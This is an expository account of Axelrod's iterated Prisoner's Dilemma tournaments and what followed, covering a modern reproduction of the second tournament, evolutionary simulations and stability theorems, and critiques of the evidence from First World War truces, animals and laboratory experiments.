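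The strategies survive as 63 short Fortran functions. On each turn, a function receives the opponent's last move, its own last move, the turn number, both scores and a random number, and returns 0 for cooperation or 1 for defection. Campbell and Knight's team removed the web formatting from the Fortran file, made the few changes that modern compilers need and wrote a Python program that calls the functions turn by turn. For several entries, the Fortran is the only surviving description. Running it avoids the errors researchers make when they rebuild a strategy from a sentence or two of prose.

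The team then ran the whole tournament 25,000 times with Axelrod's five game lengths. Most leading programs had average scores very close to those of 1980, as the table shows. The 1980 figures are Axelrod's scores divided by 151, the average number of moves.

| Program | 1980 rank | 1980 points per move | 2025 points per move | 2025 rank | Share of 25,000 runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 2.879 | 2.878 | 1 | 63.2% |
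| Champion | 2 | 2.873 | 2.791 | 12 | 0% |
| Borufsen | 3 | 2.859 | 2.861 | 2 | 31.4% |
| Cave | 4 | 2.833 | 2.826 | 4 | 0% |
| William Adams | 5 | 2.828 | 2.826 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Harrington | 8 | 2.818 | 2.826 | 5 | 2.3% |

Hotz's program came last again. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, most of them by no more than three places. Results against the five representatives still predicted the programs' overall scores well, and the team's regression on the new data had an R² of 0.957. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* compares this with 0.979, which it gives as Axelrod's R². But 0.979 was his correlation, and its square is 0.958, so the formula fits the new results as well as the old.

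TFT was thus the most likely winner in 1980, but not a certain one. Axelrod ran the tournament once, with five games for each pair, and some programs made random choices. With different random numbers, another program would have won more than a third of the time. Nine programs won at least one of the 25,000 runs, including Leyland's, which won 0.8% of them.

### Champion's program

The clearest mismatch is Champion, which fell from second place to twelfth as its average score dropped by about 12 points a game. The averages of the other programs in the table above changed by no more than about one point. TESTER also moved ten places, from 46th to 36th, but scores in the middle of the table are close together.

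After move 25, Champion's program defects only if the opponent defected on the last move, the opponent has cooperated on less than 60% of all moves so far, and a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds the opponent's cooperation rate. The program calculates this rate from a count of the opponent's cooperative moves, which the surviving code never sets to zero at the start of a game.

This matters because the functions do not receive the history of the game, so a program that needs a count has to store it between turns. In *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*, Axelrod (1993) told users to choose a compiler setting that preserves stored values from one call to the next. The same setting can carry Champion's count from one game into the next. Champion would then overestimate how cooperative its new opponent had been, and might never defect after move 25.

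Knight's team added a line to Champion's program that resets the count, and used the corrected version in its runs. The team did not deliberately change the behaviour of any other entry. Nobody knows whether the fault affected the 1980 result. If Axelrod ran each game separately, the count would have started at zero every time.

The team suggests that the mismatch could come from chance, a difference between old and new compilers, or a lost version of Champion's code. Chance is a poor explanation, because Champion's program outscored the programs now in second and third place in only one of the 25,000 runs. A lost version seems more likely. Comments in the surviving file show that Axelrod edited some of the functions in 1993, and the code he used for the final tournament is gone. The team also tried a version of Champion's program written from Axelrod's published description, and it dropped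 in the ranking too. Nobody can replay the original tournament to settle the question without the final code and the random seed, which determines the sequence of random choices.

### The program that nearly won

Borufsen's program (file name k42r) won almost a third of the runs. It has a normal mode and a defecting mode. In its normal mode it plays much like TFT, but it can recover after a spell of joint defection, in which two copies of TFT would stay stuck forever. It can also break out of alternating defections, the echo through which TFT lost so many points against JOSS in the first tournament.

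Every 25 turns, k42r checks how often the opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be playing at random or defecting almost all the time, k42r switches to its defecting mode. Against RANDOM, copying the opponent's last move, as TFT does, produces each of the four outcomes equally often and earns an average of 2.25 points a move, while steady defection earns 3. Over a game of average length, the totals are about 340 points and 453. In Axelrod's published results, k42r scored more than 400 against RANDOM, and TFT scored less.

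But RANDOM was only one of 63 opponents, and k42r's other additions rarely helped because most games settled into cooperation. Against four of the five representatives, k42r scored the same as TFT, and against TRANQUILIZER it scored 6.6 points lower. Its additions gained too few points to make up the difference.

If k42r had won in 1980, most of what Axelrod said about the winner would still have applied, because k42r is also nice, retaliatory and forgiving. The exception is that the winner would not have been the simplest program, since k42r is one of the longer entries.

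### Up to four more contestants

Knight's team also tested how much the result depended on who happened to enter. It took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python that had not been in the tournament and played all 272 strategies against one another, with 250 repetitions of each game length. From these results it could work out who would have won each of the 78,760,605 hypothetical tournaments in which Axelrod had also received one, two, three or four of the extra strategies.

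| Extra strategies | Tournaments | Won by TFT | Won by k42r | Won by any original entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 98.2% |

The newcomers almost never won, although they included strategies far more sophisticated than anything from 1980. They changed the result mostly by helping k42r finish ahead of TFT. TFT's share of victories fell steadily as the number of newcomers rose to three, then jumped back up with four. That is odd, since the team built all four sets of tournaments from the same game results, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the general pattern.

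Knight does not take the pattern as a sign of TFT's strength. Even with four newcomers, the original programs make up 94% of the field, so the exercise mainly shows how well that field suited TFT. He calls it a mistake to generalise from the tournament.

The contestants' knowledge of the first result helps explain the fit. Many had read that TFT won, so they wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with programs like it. In the reproduced tournament, programs cooperated on 75% of moves on average, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. In such a field, TFT gets full cooperation from most opponents and loses little to the rest because it retaliates immediately.

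Axelrod valued the second tournament, and Knight distrusts it, because the contestants knew which program to beat. None of them beat it, which is good evidence that TFT was hard to improve on among people who had read the report. The result is much weaker evidence about opponents who had not read it, because the report had helped shape the field.

### One move in a hundred goes wrong

In its last test on the original field, the team added noise by giving each move a 1% chance of flipping from cooperation to defection or the reverse. TFT fell to 28th. Axelrod's 1984 book mentions that TFT won a similar test on the smaller field of the first tournament, with a 1% chance of misperceiving the opponent's move.

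| Program | Rank in 1980 | Rank with 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| k65r | 47 | 1 |
| REVISED DOWNING (Quayle's entry) | 38 | 6 |
| REVISED DOWNING (Downing's entry) | 40 | 7 |
| k42r | 3 | 8 |
| TFT | 1 | 28 |
| TIT FOR TWO TATS | 24 | 38 |
| Champion | 2 | 44 |

Mark Batell wrote the winner, k65r, according to the list of entries in Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*. The ranks in the table come from the full ranking in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The paper's text puts k42r tenth, still well ahead of TFT.

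TFT suffered because one accidental defection against another reciprocating program could start the same alternating echo as JOSS's deliberate defections. k42r had a device for escaping echoes, which was of little use in 1980 but now helped it. TIT FOR TWO TATS also fell, so tolerance alone was not enough. Average cooperation across the field dropped from 75% to 65% of moves. The winner cooperated on 61% of its moves and TFT on 70%, and in general the programs that cooperated somewhat less than their opponents did better.

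The contestants of 1980 wrote their strategies for a game without errors. Many would probably have included a way to correct errors if the rules had mentioned them, so the new ranking doesn't reliably show who would have won a noisy tournament at the time.

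## Whether reciprocity spreads and lasts: simulations and theorems from 1980

In both tournaments each program appeared once, and the field stayed the same throughout. Outside a tournament, successful behaviour tends to attract imitators and unsuccessful behaviour to disappear. A strategy that does well at first might therefore do badly once its easiest opponents have gone. Axelrod tested TFT against a changing field in 1980. In 1981 he published theorems on whether a population that already uses TFT can keep newcomers out, and whether TFT can establish itself among defectors.

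### A population that copies success

Axelrod's test was an ecological simulation, in which strategies become more or less common according to their scores but no new ones appear. He described animals of one species that meet repeatedly, each using one of the tournament programs. A round of the tournament stands for one generation, and a program that scores twice as much as another leaves twice as many offspring. The same arithmetic can also represent people who stick with what has worked, people who copy others who do better, or members of Congress who lose their seats if their approach fails.

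In each generation, the simulation first calculates every strategy's average score against the current population, weighting opponents by how common they are. It then multiplies each strategy's share of the population by its score and divides by the population's average score, so that the shares still add up to one. If xᵢ is a strategy's share, fᵢ its score and f̄ the population's average score, its next share is xᵢfᵢ/f̄.

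Suppose that a population contains only ALLC, ALLD and TFT, and that w = 0.9. The expected totals per game are:

| | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **ALLD** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If each strategy starts with a third of the population, ALLC averages 20 points, ALLD 24.67 and TFT 23, and the population averages 22.56. ALLC's share therefore falls from 33.3% to 33.3 × 20/22.56 = 29.6%. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

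| Generation | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 39.0% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 41.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 | 16.0% | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 25.9% | 60.5% |
| 15 | 13.7% | 5.3% | 81.1% |
| 20 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 85.6% |

ALLD grows at first by exploiting ALLC. As ALLC becomes scarcer, ALLD earns less, and from generation 3 TFT outscores it. ALLD peaks in generation 5 and has almost disappeared by generation 20. ALLC survives at about 14% of the population because, without ALLD, it earns exactly as much as TFT.

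The outcome depends on the starting proportions. If ALLC begins with 90% of the population and ALLD and TFT with 5% each, ALLD gains so much by exploiting ALLC that it reaches 97% by generation 11. TFT is then down to 2%, and its players meet each other too rarely for it to recover. In 1988 the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Juan Carlos Martinez Coll studied populations of these three strategies. They found that cooperation spreads only if there are enough conditional cooperators relative to defectors, according to *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann 2000), a review of work that followed Axelrod's.

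They also found two changes that hurt TFT. One was a penalty for complexity. TFT has to remember the last move and ALLC does not, so if memory lowers a player's score at all, ALLC does slightly better than TFT in a population of only those two. ALLC then replaces TFT until ALLD can exploit the population. The other change was an elimination contest, in which players who lose a match drop out. TFT never outscores an opponent, so this format favors ALLD, much as counting wins would have done in the first tournament.

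### Axelrod's thousand generations

Axelrod ran the same procedure on the 63 programs of the second tournament, using its scores and starting with equal shares. By the fifth generation the eleven lowest-ranked programs had fallen to half their original size. By the fiftieth the bottom third of the ranking had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had started to shrink. TFT led throughout. After a thousand generations it had roughly a seventh of the population and was still growing faster than any other program. According to Hoffmann, reciprocating strategies together made up about three quarters of the population.

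Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations. It gained by exploiting weaker programs, and as these died out it could no longer keep up with the nice ones. By the thousandth generation it was extinct. Axelrod concluded that a strategy that succeeds by exploiting unsuccessful ones eventually eliminates the strategies it depends on. ALLD rises and falls in the same way in the three-strategy example.

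The speed of the process depends on the absolute size of the scores, and Axelrod noted that he relied on this nowhere else in his book. Adding 10 points to every payoff would leave the dilemma unchanged, but the strategies' scores would differ by a smaller proportion, so their shares would change more slowly. Even with the original payoffs, TFT had beaten Champion's program by only 0.2%, and that lead took a long time to show.

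TFT's share in the simulation was modest because nice programs earn the same from one another, so the shares stop changing once the programs that defect first have gone. TFT gained its lead over the other nice programs before then, and afterwards it was the largest of several survivors.

### The finite game

The scores in Axelrod's table came from games of five fixed lengths, the longest 308 moves. The economist John Nachbar objected in a 1989 RAND report that Axelrod had therefore simulated a finitely repeated game, in which backward induction leads to defection in every round. In a population of TFT players, each player earns 453 points in a 151-move game. A player who follows TFT through move 150 and defects on move 151 earns 455 against them.

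No entrant could write such a program for the second tournament, because nobody knew when the games would end. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1992), showed how much their absence mattered. In the full finite game, the only equilibrium outcome is constant defection. Among Axelrod's 63 programs, there was no equilibrium in which everyone used the same program and always defected, but there was a continuous range of equilibria in which everyone always cooperated. This is because nice programs all score equally well against each other, so their shares of the population can vary as long as enough of them retaliate.

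Nachbar then ran simulations that kept the finite game's equilibria, including games of two rounds and six rounds in which players could remember the whole game. Cooperation eventually died out, but it could last a long time first because the population sometimes came close to settling down while many players still partly cooperated. In the 151-move example, the late defector's advantage is 2 points in 453, so its share would grow only 0.4% faster than TFT's per generation.

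The economist Bruce Linster studied the game without a fixed end in *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1992). He also reran Axelrod's simulation with the 63 programs, and Binmore reports that the results were similar. TFT was again the most common strategy, with a little more than a sixth of the population. Nachbar was right about the game Axelrod had simulated, but the error made little difference because none of the programs could exploit it.

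### Other starting points and other fields

TFT's lead depended much more on the starting shares. TFT had won five of Axelrod's six hypothetical tournaments. Binmore describes these tournaments as six starting points for the ecological simulation, but Axelrod simulated no later generations of them. Linster tested starting points systematically and found that TFT ended as the most common strategy from only about a quarter of them. That is still far more than the one in 63 it would get if every program had an equal chance.

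Linster also suspected that the contestants' knowledge of the first result had biased the field towards TFT. He preferred to include every strategy that an automaton with at most two states can carry out, so that nobody picked the entries. An automaton with one cooperating and one defecting state has four transitions, each of which can lead to either state, and it can start in either state, which makes 32 designs. Eight of these never leave their starting state, so they are equivalent to ALLC or ALLD. The other 24, plus ALLC and ALLD, make 26 strategies.

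From many different starting shares, GRIM took more than half of this population. GRIM is nice and retaliates, but it never forgives. It probably succeeded partly because the list contains strategies that pay little attention to their opponent, such as one that alternates between cooperation and defection. TFT averages 2.5 points a move against an alternator, because it copies each move one step late. GRIM averages 3, because it defects on every move after the alternator's first defection. TFT had the same weakness against RANDOM in the first tournament.

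People would rarely use many of these 26 strategies, so Linster's field is no more natural than Axelrod's. But Axelrod attributed TFT's success partly to forgiveness, along with niceness, retaliation and clarity, and forgiveness helps only if enough opponents in the field return to cooperation when forgiven. GRIM also kept its lead when Linster let random changes introduce strategies, while ALLC and TFT spread less.

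Binmore gives an example in which even niceness is unnecessary. He replaces ALLD in the three-strategy population with TAT-FOR-TIT, which defects until the other player defects too. Two TAT-FOR-TIT players defect once and then cooperate from then on, so at w = 0.9 each earns 28 points. Against them, TFT earns about 18 and ALLC earns nothing. A population of TAT-FOR-TIT players therefore keeps both out, just as a population of TFT players keeps out TAT-FOR-TIT. Which strategy takes over depends on the starting shares.

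### When TFT can keep newcomers out

The theorems of 1981 don't depend on a chosen field of strategies, because a newcomer may use any strategy. They build on the work of the biologist John Maynard Smith, who imagined a population in which everyone uses one strategy, B, until a single newcomer arrives with another, A. With only one newcomer, everyone almost always meets players of B. Let V(A|B) be A's expected total payoff against B. Axelrod said that A invades B if V(A|B) > V(B|B), and that B is collectively stable if no strategy can invade it. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both players to use B.

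To find out when TFT is collectively stable, consider the best a newcomer could do against it. TFT responds only to the last move, so the newcomer is always in one of two situations: TFT is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. Whatever is best in one of these situations is best each time it recurs. That leaves three plans worth comparing:

| Plan against TFT | Expected total | w = 0.6 | w = 0.9 |
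|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − w) | 7.5 | 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | (T + wS)/(1 − w²) | 7.8 | 26.3 |
| Always defect | T + wP/(1 − w) | 6.5 | 14 |

Constant defection earns the same against TFT as against GRIM, so it cannot invade TFT if w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the condition already derived for GRIM. With Axelrod's payoffs, this threshold is 1/2. Alternation cannot invade if (T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w² gives T + wS ≤ R + wR, or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), a threshold of 2/3. TFT is therefore collectively stable if and only if w is at least the larger of the two thresholds, here 2/3.

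TFT needs a longer future than GRIM because it forgives. An alternator can return to cooperation with TFT after every defection by accepting one S payoff, whereas GRIM never cooperates again after a defection. The second condition for a Prisoner's Dilemma, 2R > T + S, makes T − R smaller than R − S, so some w below 1 always makes alternation unprofitable.

Axelrod extended the argument to other strategies. Any strategy that is ever the first to cooperate needs a large enough w, since ALLD would otherwise exploit it. A nice strategy must also have some chance of retaliating later against the first defection, or a newcomer could make that defection without penalty. TIT FOR TWO TATS fails this condition because it ignores isolated defections. At w = 0.9, a player that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns about 40 points against it, while two TIT FOR TWO TATS players earn 30 each.

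His most general theorem gives an exact rule for deciding when a collectively stable strategy B must defect. On move n, B must do so whenever the other player's points so far exceed

V(B|B) − wⁿ⁻¹[T + wP/(1 − w)].

The second term is what the other player could still collect by defecting forever if B cooperated on this move and defected on all later ones. B can thus cooperate whenever being exploited once more would not let the other player total more than B earns against itself. At w = 0.9, a nice strategy can cooperate through six opening defections and still be collectively stable, provided that it defects from then on whenever the other player's total is above the limit. Very many strategies meet the condition, so collective stability does not single out TFT.

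ALLD meets it too, for any payoffs and any w, because nobody can earn more than P per move against a player who never cooperates.

### How a few cooperators can invade ALLD

A single TFT player among ALLD players scores 9 points at w = 0.9, one less than the natives' 10. If TFT players arrive in a group and sometimes meet one another, they earn 30 points in those games. Let p be the proportion of a TFT player's games that are with other members of the group. TFT does better than ALLD if

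30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

A small group of reciprocators can outscore the defectors around them if slightly under 5% of the group's meetings are with each other. The defectors' average score hardly changes, because they rarely meet members of the group. Axelrod imagined a business school class that learned to start by cooperating and to reciprocate. Its graduates would profit from the lesson if one in twenty of their dealings were with classmates.

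With Axelrod's payoffs the general condition is p > (1 − w)/(3 − w), so longer relationships make invasion easier. At w = 0.5, TFT players need more than a fifth of their games to be with one another. At the second tournament's w of 0.99654, they need about one in 580. Axelrod's book says that one in a thousand is enough, which is slightly too few. As TFT players become more common, they have less need to meet one another more often than chance. At w = 0.9, once they are more than a seventeenth of the population, they outscore ALLD even if players meet at random. In the simulation that began with 90% ALLC, TFT started just below this level, at 5%, and its share only fell.

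No strategy can invade ALLD with a smaller p than TFT needs. The strategies that need the smallest p eventually cooperate even if the other player never has. After that, they never cooperate with ALLD again but always cooperate with players using the same strategy. TFT and GRIM both do this.

ALLD players cannot invade TFT in the same way. If everyone uses a nice strategy, each player already earns R on every move, the most that two players with the same strategy can average. Members of an invading group therefore gain no advantage over the natives by meeting one another. The group can succeed only if its members do better against the natives than the natives do against each other, in which case a single newcomer could also invade. Axelrod concluded that cooperation works like a ratchet, since no group can reverse it once a small group has started it.

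He also proved a version for players who meet only their neighbours and copy the most successful one nearby. On a rectangular grid, for example, any collectively stable strategy can prevent a single newcomer from taking over the whole territory. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a 1981 article that shares its title with the later book, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, do well among many different strategies and resist invasion once established. The condition on w did not require simultaneous moves, so the argument could also cover animals that take turns helping each other.

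### Newcomers that score the same

Collective stability rules out newcomers that score more than the natives, but it sets no condition on those that score the same. Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy covers both cases. Linster gives its two conditions. No newcomer may score more against the natives than the natives score against one another. If a newcomer scores the same, the natives must score more against the newcomer than it scores against its own kind.

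TFT fails the second condition. At w = 0.9, TFT and ALLC players each earn 30 points whether they meet their own strategy or the other, so every comparison is a tie. In a note to his book, Axelrod wrote that collective and evolutionary stability are equivalent for nice strategies, but TFT is a counterexample. The economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma meets the stricter definition.

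Because of this tie, selection does not remove ALLC. In a finite population, chance differences in how many imitators each player leaves can raise ALLC's share while everyone goes on cooperating. A newcomer who always defects expects 14 points against TFT and 50 against ALLC. If ALLC's share is c, the newcomer averages 14(1 − c) + 50c, which exceeds the residents' 30 once c passes 16/36, or about 44%. ALLD can then invade, and if TFT has become rare enough, ALLD takes over, as it did in the example that began with 90% ALLC.

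### No pure strategy is safe

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved a stronger result in 1987. In their example, selection rather than luck displaces TFT. Suppose that a TFT population contains a few players of Suspicious TFT, which defects on the first move and then copies, and a few of TIT FOR TWO TATS. At w = 0.9 the totals against Suspicious TFT differ:

| Strategy | Against TFT | Against Suspicious TFT |
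|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 23.7 |
| TIT FOR TWO TATS | 30 | 27 |

TFT answers Suspicious TFT's opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting forever. TIT FOR TWO TATS ignores that defection, and both players cooperate from the second move. TIT FOR TWO TATS therefore scores slightly more than TFT overall and spreads, as long as new players of Suspicious TFT keep appearing. Axelrod's proof that groups cannot invade a nice strategy still holds, but it covers only groups whose members all use the same strategy.

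The theorem says that if w is large enough and any strategy can appear by mutation, then for any pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses its moves at random, there is some mixture of newcomers that can invade it. A pure strategy always plays its own copy in the same way, so most of its instructions go unused. One newcomer can differ from the natives only in those unused instructions, so it scores as well against the natives as they do against each other. A second newcomer can make moves that bring those instructions into use, and the first then scores more against it than the natives do. Linster reports that Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware later showed that no finite mixture of strategies is evolutionarily stable either.

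Boyd and Lorberbaum doubted that mutation could produce every strategy, so they thought reciprocity might still flourish. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak gave a different reply in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (1995). Under a weaker definition of stability that allows ties, infinitely many strategies are stable, both cooperative and uncooperative, but they differ in how large an invasion they can withstand. Conditionally cooperative strategies such as TFT withstand the largest. For example, with only TFT and ALLD present and w = 0.9, ALLD declines once TFT makes up 6% of the population, so TFT can withstand an invasion by ALLD of up to 94%.

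This is a good reason to expect reciprocity to last longer than defection, but drift can still gradually build up a large share of ALLC. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, studied what they call indirect invasions, in which a newcomer that scores the same as the natives spreads by chance and lets in another strategy that could not have entered alone. They proved that if w is large enough, no strategy can resist every indirect invasion.

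Defection is vulnerable in the same way. Suspicious TFT never cooperates with ALLD or with its own kind, so it can drift into an ALLD population. This lets in a strategy that cooperates on its first two moves and then copies. At w = 0.9, the natives earn 10 points against each other, while the newcomer earns 27 against Suspicious TFT and 8.1 against ALLD. It therefore does better than the natives once Suspicious TFT makes up about 10% of the population. ALLC must reach 44% of a TFT population before ALLD can invade, so cooperation is harder to overturn, at least by these two routes.

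García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, checked the theory by simulation. Strategies were finite automata with no limit on the number of states, and each population started with only ALLD. Players met in random pairs, with a 0.75 chance of another round after each one and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each new player had a one in 10,000 chance of a mutation that added or deleted a state, or changed a move or a transition. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves away from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

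They concluded that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles, and that the amount of cooperation depends more on which mutations are likely. The theorem does not determine how long each phase lasts, so a population could still cooperate most of the time. It also assumes that players make no mistakes. Hoffmann found similar cycles over thousands of generations, but when he and Waring added errors, the cycles stopped because ALLC and TFT no longer earned the same.

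## The 1984 book and the objections to it

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod presented the tournaments and theorems to general readers and drew practical advice from them. He wanted to know when cooperation can arise among self-interested players with no authority above them. Thomas Hobbes had answered in the seventeenth century that it could not. According to Hoffmann, other authors had cited Axelrod's work more than 2,500 times by 2000. Some popular accounts claimed far more than he had. Binmore quotes a 1995 book by the science writer Lyall Watson, who wrote that TFT was the only strategy known to resist all invaders. But Axelrod had proved that ALLD keeps out any single newcomer, whatever the payoffs and the value of w.

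### Four properties and four rules

Axelrod attributed TFT's success to four properties. Its niceness keeps it out of unnecessary trouble, its retaliation discourages the other player from continuing to defect, and its forgiveness helps restore cooperation. Its clarity lets the other player work out what it is doing and see that cooperation is the best reply. Players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gain by being understood because they need each other's cooperation, whereas chess players gain by hiding their intentions because any mistake by the opponent helps them.

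He also gave readers four rules: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever.

The rule about envy came partly from Axelrod's classes. He often had pairs of students play several dozen moves as if each point were worth a dollar, and told them not to care whether they scored more or less than their partner. They compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and both ended up with less than they could have had. The social scientist James March, who knew the game well, made a similar mistake against one of Axelrod's programs. He was delighted to be outscoring it and did not notice that both were doing badly. Axelrod suggested that players instead compare their score with what someone else could have scored in their place against the same opponent.

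Axelrod attached conditions to the other rules. A player who is unlikely to meet the other again does better to defect at once. The right amount of forgiveness depends on whether the greater danger is an endless exchange of retaliation or an opponent who exploits leniency. He thought that answering each defection with roughly one defection would work well in many settings, but admitted that nobody had entered strategies with slightly different ratios.

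Axelrod used "too clever" to describe three kinds of mistake. Some programs tried to maximise their score as if the other player's behaviour were fixed. That works for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the decision does not affect the weather, but an opponent reacts to what a program does. GRIM relied on a threat so severe that it hurt its own score. Other programs were so complicated that their moves looked random, which gave opponents no reason to cooperate.

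### What the tournaments measured

The tournaments measured how particular programs scored against particular fields, and they support some of these claims much better than others. The evidence for niceness is strong within those fields, since nice programs took most of the top places in both rankings. The evidence for retaliation is also direct, since TESTER could exploit TIT FOR TWO TATS but not TFT.

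The best comparison for judging forgiveness is GRIM, which never forgives a defection. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, noted that GRIM came last among the 39 nice programs in the second tournament. In theory, its threat of permanent retaliation gives the other player the strongest possible reason to cooperate. But GRIM cannot announce the threat, so an opponent that tries one defection learns of it too late.

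Neither tournament tested clarity, because most programs followed fixed rules and could not learn to understand an opponent. Axelrod's argument was partly about the programs' writers, who expected to meet TFT, could recognise it and knew that trying to exploit it would not benefit them. In the second tournament, TFT's fame may have helped it as much as its simple moves did.

The advice against cleverness has mixed support, since longer programs did neither better nor worse than short ones in the second tournament.

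### Truces on the Western Front

The book's best-known evidence from outside the tournaments is in its fourth chapter, which *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* reprints. In the First World War, British and German soldiers in many sectors avoided harming each other between large battles, against their commanders' wishes. Axelrod's account of this "live and let live" system relied on a 1980 study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who drew on diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

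Axelrod treated the opposing battalions, of about a thousand men each, as the players. They could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Killing enemy soldiers improved a battalion's chances if commanders later ordered a major battle in the sector, so shooting to kill was the better choice whether or not the other side did the same (T > R and P > S). Both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing (R > P). The game was repeated because the same units faced each other for long periods.

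Restraint often began by accident. Both sides brought up food at the same hours, or heavy rain stopped the fighting, and the quiet sometimes continued afterwards. Soldiers also showed that they could retaliate. German snipers, for example, fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. When a battalion left the front, its men explained the local understandings to their replacements. Truces broke down when headquarters ordered raids on enemy trenches. Units could fake a patrol, but a raid had to produce either prisoners or casualties, and each raid provoked another.

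The political scientist Joanne Gowa objected to this reading in her review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986). In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued independently that the soldiers were not generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a summary on the political science site Good Authority, he wrote that not shooting was safer and that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get men to shoot.

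Axelrod's tournament payoffs can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the risk a soldier takes by shooting is equivalent to losing 3 points. T then falls from 5 to 2 and P from 1 to −2, while R stays at 3 and S at 0. Holding fire is now better whatever the enemy does, even in a single encounter, so reciprocity isn't needed to explain it. If the risk is equivalent to losing less than 1 point, the dilemma remains. A reader of *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*, a post on Gelman's blog, defended Axelrod by arguing that the soldiers met repeatedly. But repetition matters only if shooting is the better choice in a single encounter, which is the point in dispute.

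The answer probably varied with the weapon. A rifleman who fired could draw fire at once, but artillery was much less exposed. One British soldier wrote in 1915 that shelling the enemy's crowded supply road would be "child's play", but that the British refrained because the Germans would then stop British rations. This restraint was reciprocal, and it is hard to explain by the immediate danger of firing.

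In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (2015), the philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova object that the model explains little even if the payoffs fit. Ashworth estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time, and the model does not explain why they arose in some places and not in others. Ashworth's explanation depends largely on the difference between elite units, which rarely made truces, and ordinary ones. Two TFT players would never break a truce, yet breaches were common. Soldiers often answered a breach with three of their own. If both sides had followed that rule strictly, one shot would have led to 3, then 9, then 27. Axelrod thought that the side at fault usually accepted the heavier reply, whereas TFT would have retaliated.

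Binmore adds that the two sides did not begin by cooperating, as TFT does. Two TFT players who are both defecting never return to cooperation, so the cooperation that began with rain and mealtimes could not have come from TFT alone. Axelrod also described how soldiers began to care about the men opposite after long restraint, which he interpreted as a change in the payoffs that his model left out. When a salvo landed during one truce, a German climbed onto the parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery.

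The case is therefore good evidence that enemies can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate, but weak evidence for TFT. Axelrod picked it as an illustration from a huge number of possible historical events and did not expect it to convince many people. Northcott and Alexandrova report that textbooks still use it as a prime example, and found few other detailed applications of the game to real events.

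### Sticklebacks and other animals

In a chapter written with Hamilton, Axelrod predicted that cooperation between unrelated organisms would depend on lasting contact. Some evidence fits. Small fish that eat parasites off larger ones live on coasts and reefs, where the same animals keep meeting, and this seems to be unknown in the open sea. Male territorial birds react more aggressively to a stranger's song than to a neighbour's. Other applications were speculative, such as the idea that chromosomes "defect" against each other in ageing egg cells, and later research has not supported all of them.

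The biologist Manfred Milinski tested reciprocity in sticklebacks in 1987. Sticklebacks that notice a predator often swim towards it in pairs to inspect it. A fish that hangs back learns from its companion's approach while taking less risk, which amounts to defecting. Milinski gave single fish a mirror, set so that the reflection either kept level with the fish or lagged a few centimetres behind. The fish usually went closer to the predator when its apparent companion kept level, as a reciprocator would.

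A simpler explanation is that a stickleback might go closer with a companion because it is safer, not to reward the companion. Two fish side by side distract a predator, which cuts the danger by more than half. The payoffs also may not form a Prisoner's Dilemma, because S is greater than P if a fish would rather inspect the predator alone than not inspect it at all.

Northcott and Alexandrova cite two reviews that raise this problem for animals generally. In 1995 Clements and Stephens found no evidence of cooperation between unrelated animals in any situation whose payoffs were known to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2002 Johnson and colleagues doubted the claims for predator inspection, parasite removal and lions that defend territory together, and accepted only one case, which involved a virus.

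### People and governments

In the laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so there is less doubt about which game people are playing. In work published in 2019, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had subjects play repeated games that ended after a random number of rounds. They asked each subject to specify a strategy by choosing an opening move and a reply to each possible outcome of the previous round. Most of the strategies chosen were ALLD, TFT or GRIM, and the proportions varied with the payoffs and the probability of another round.

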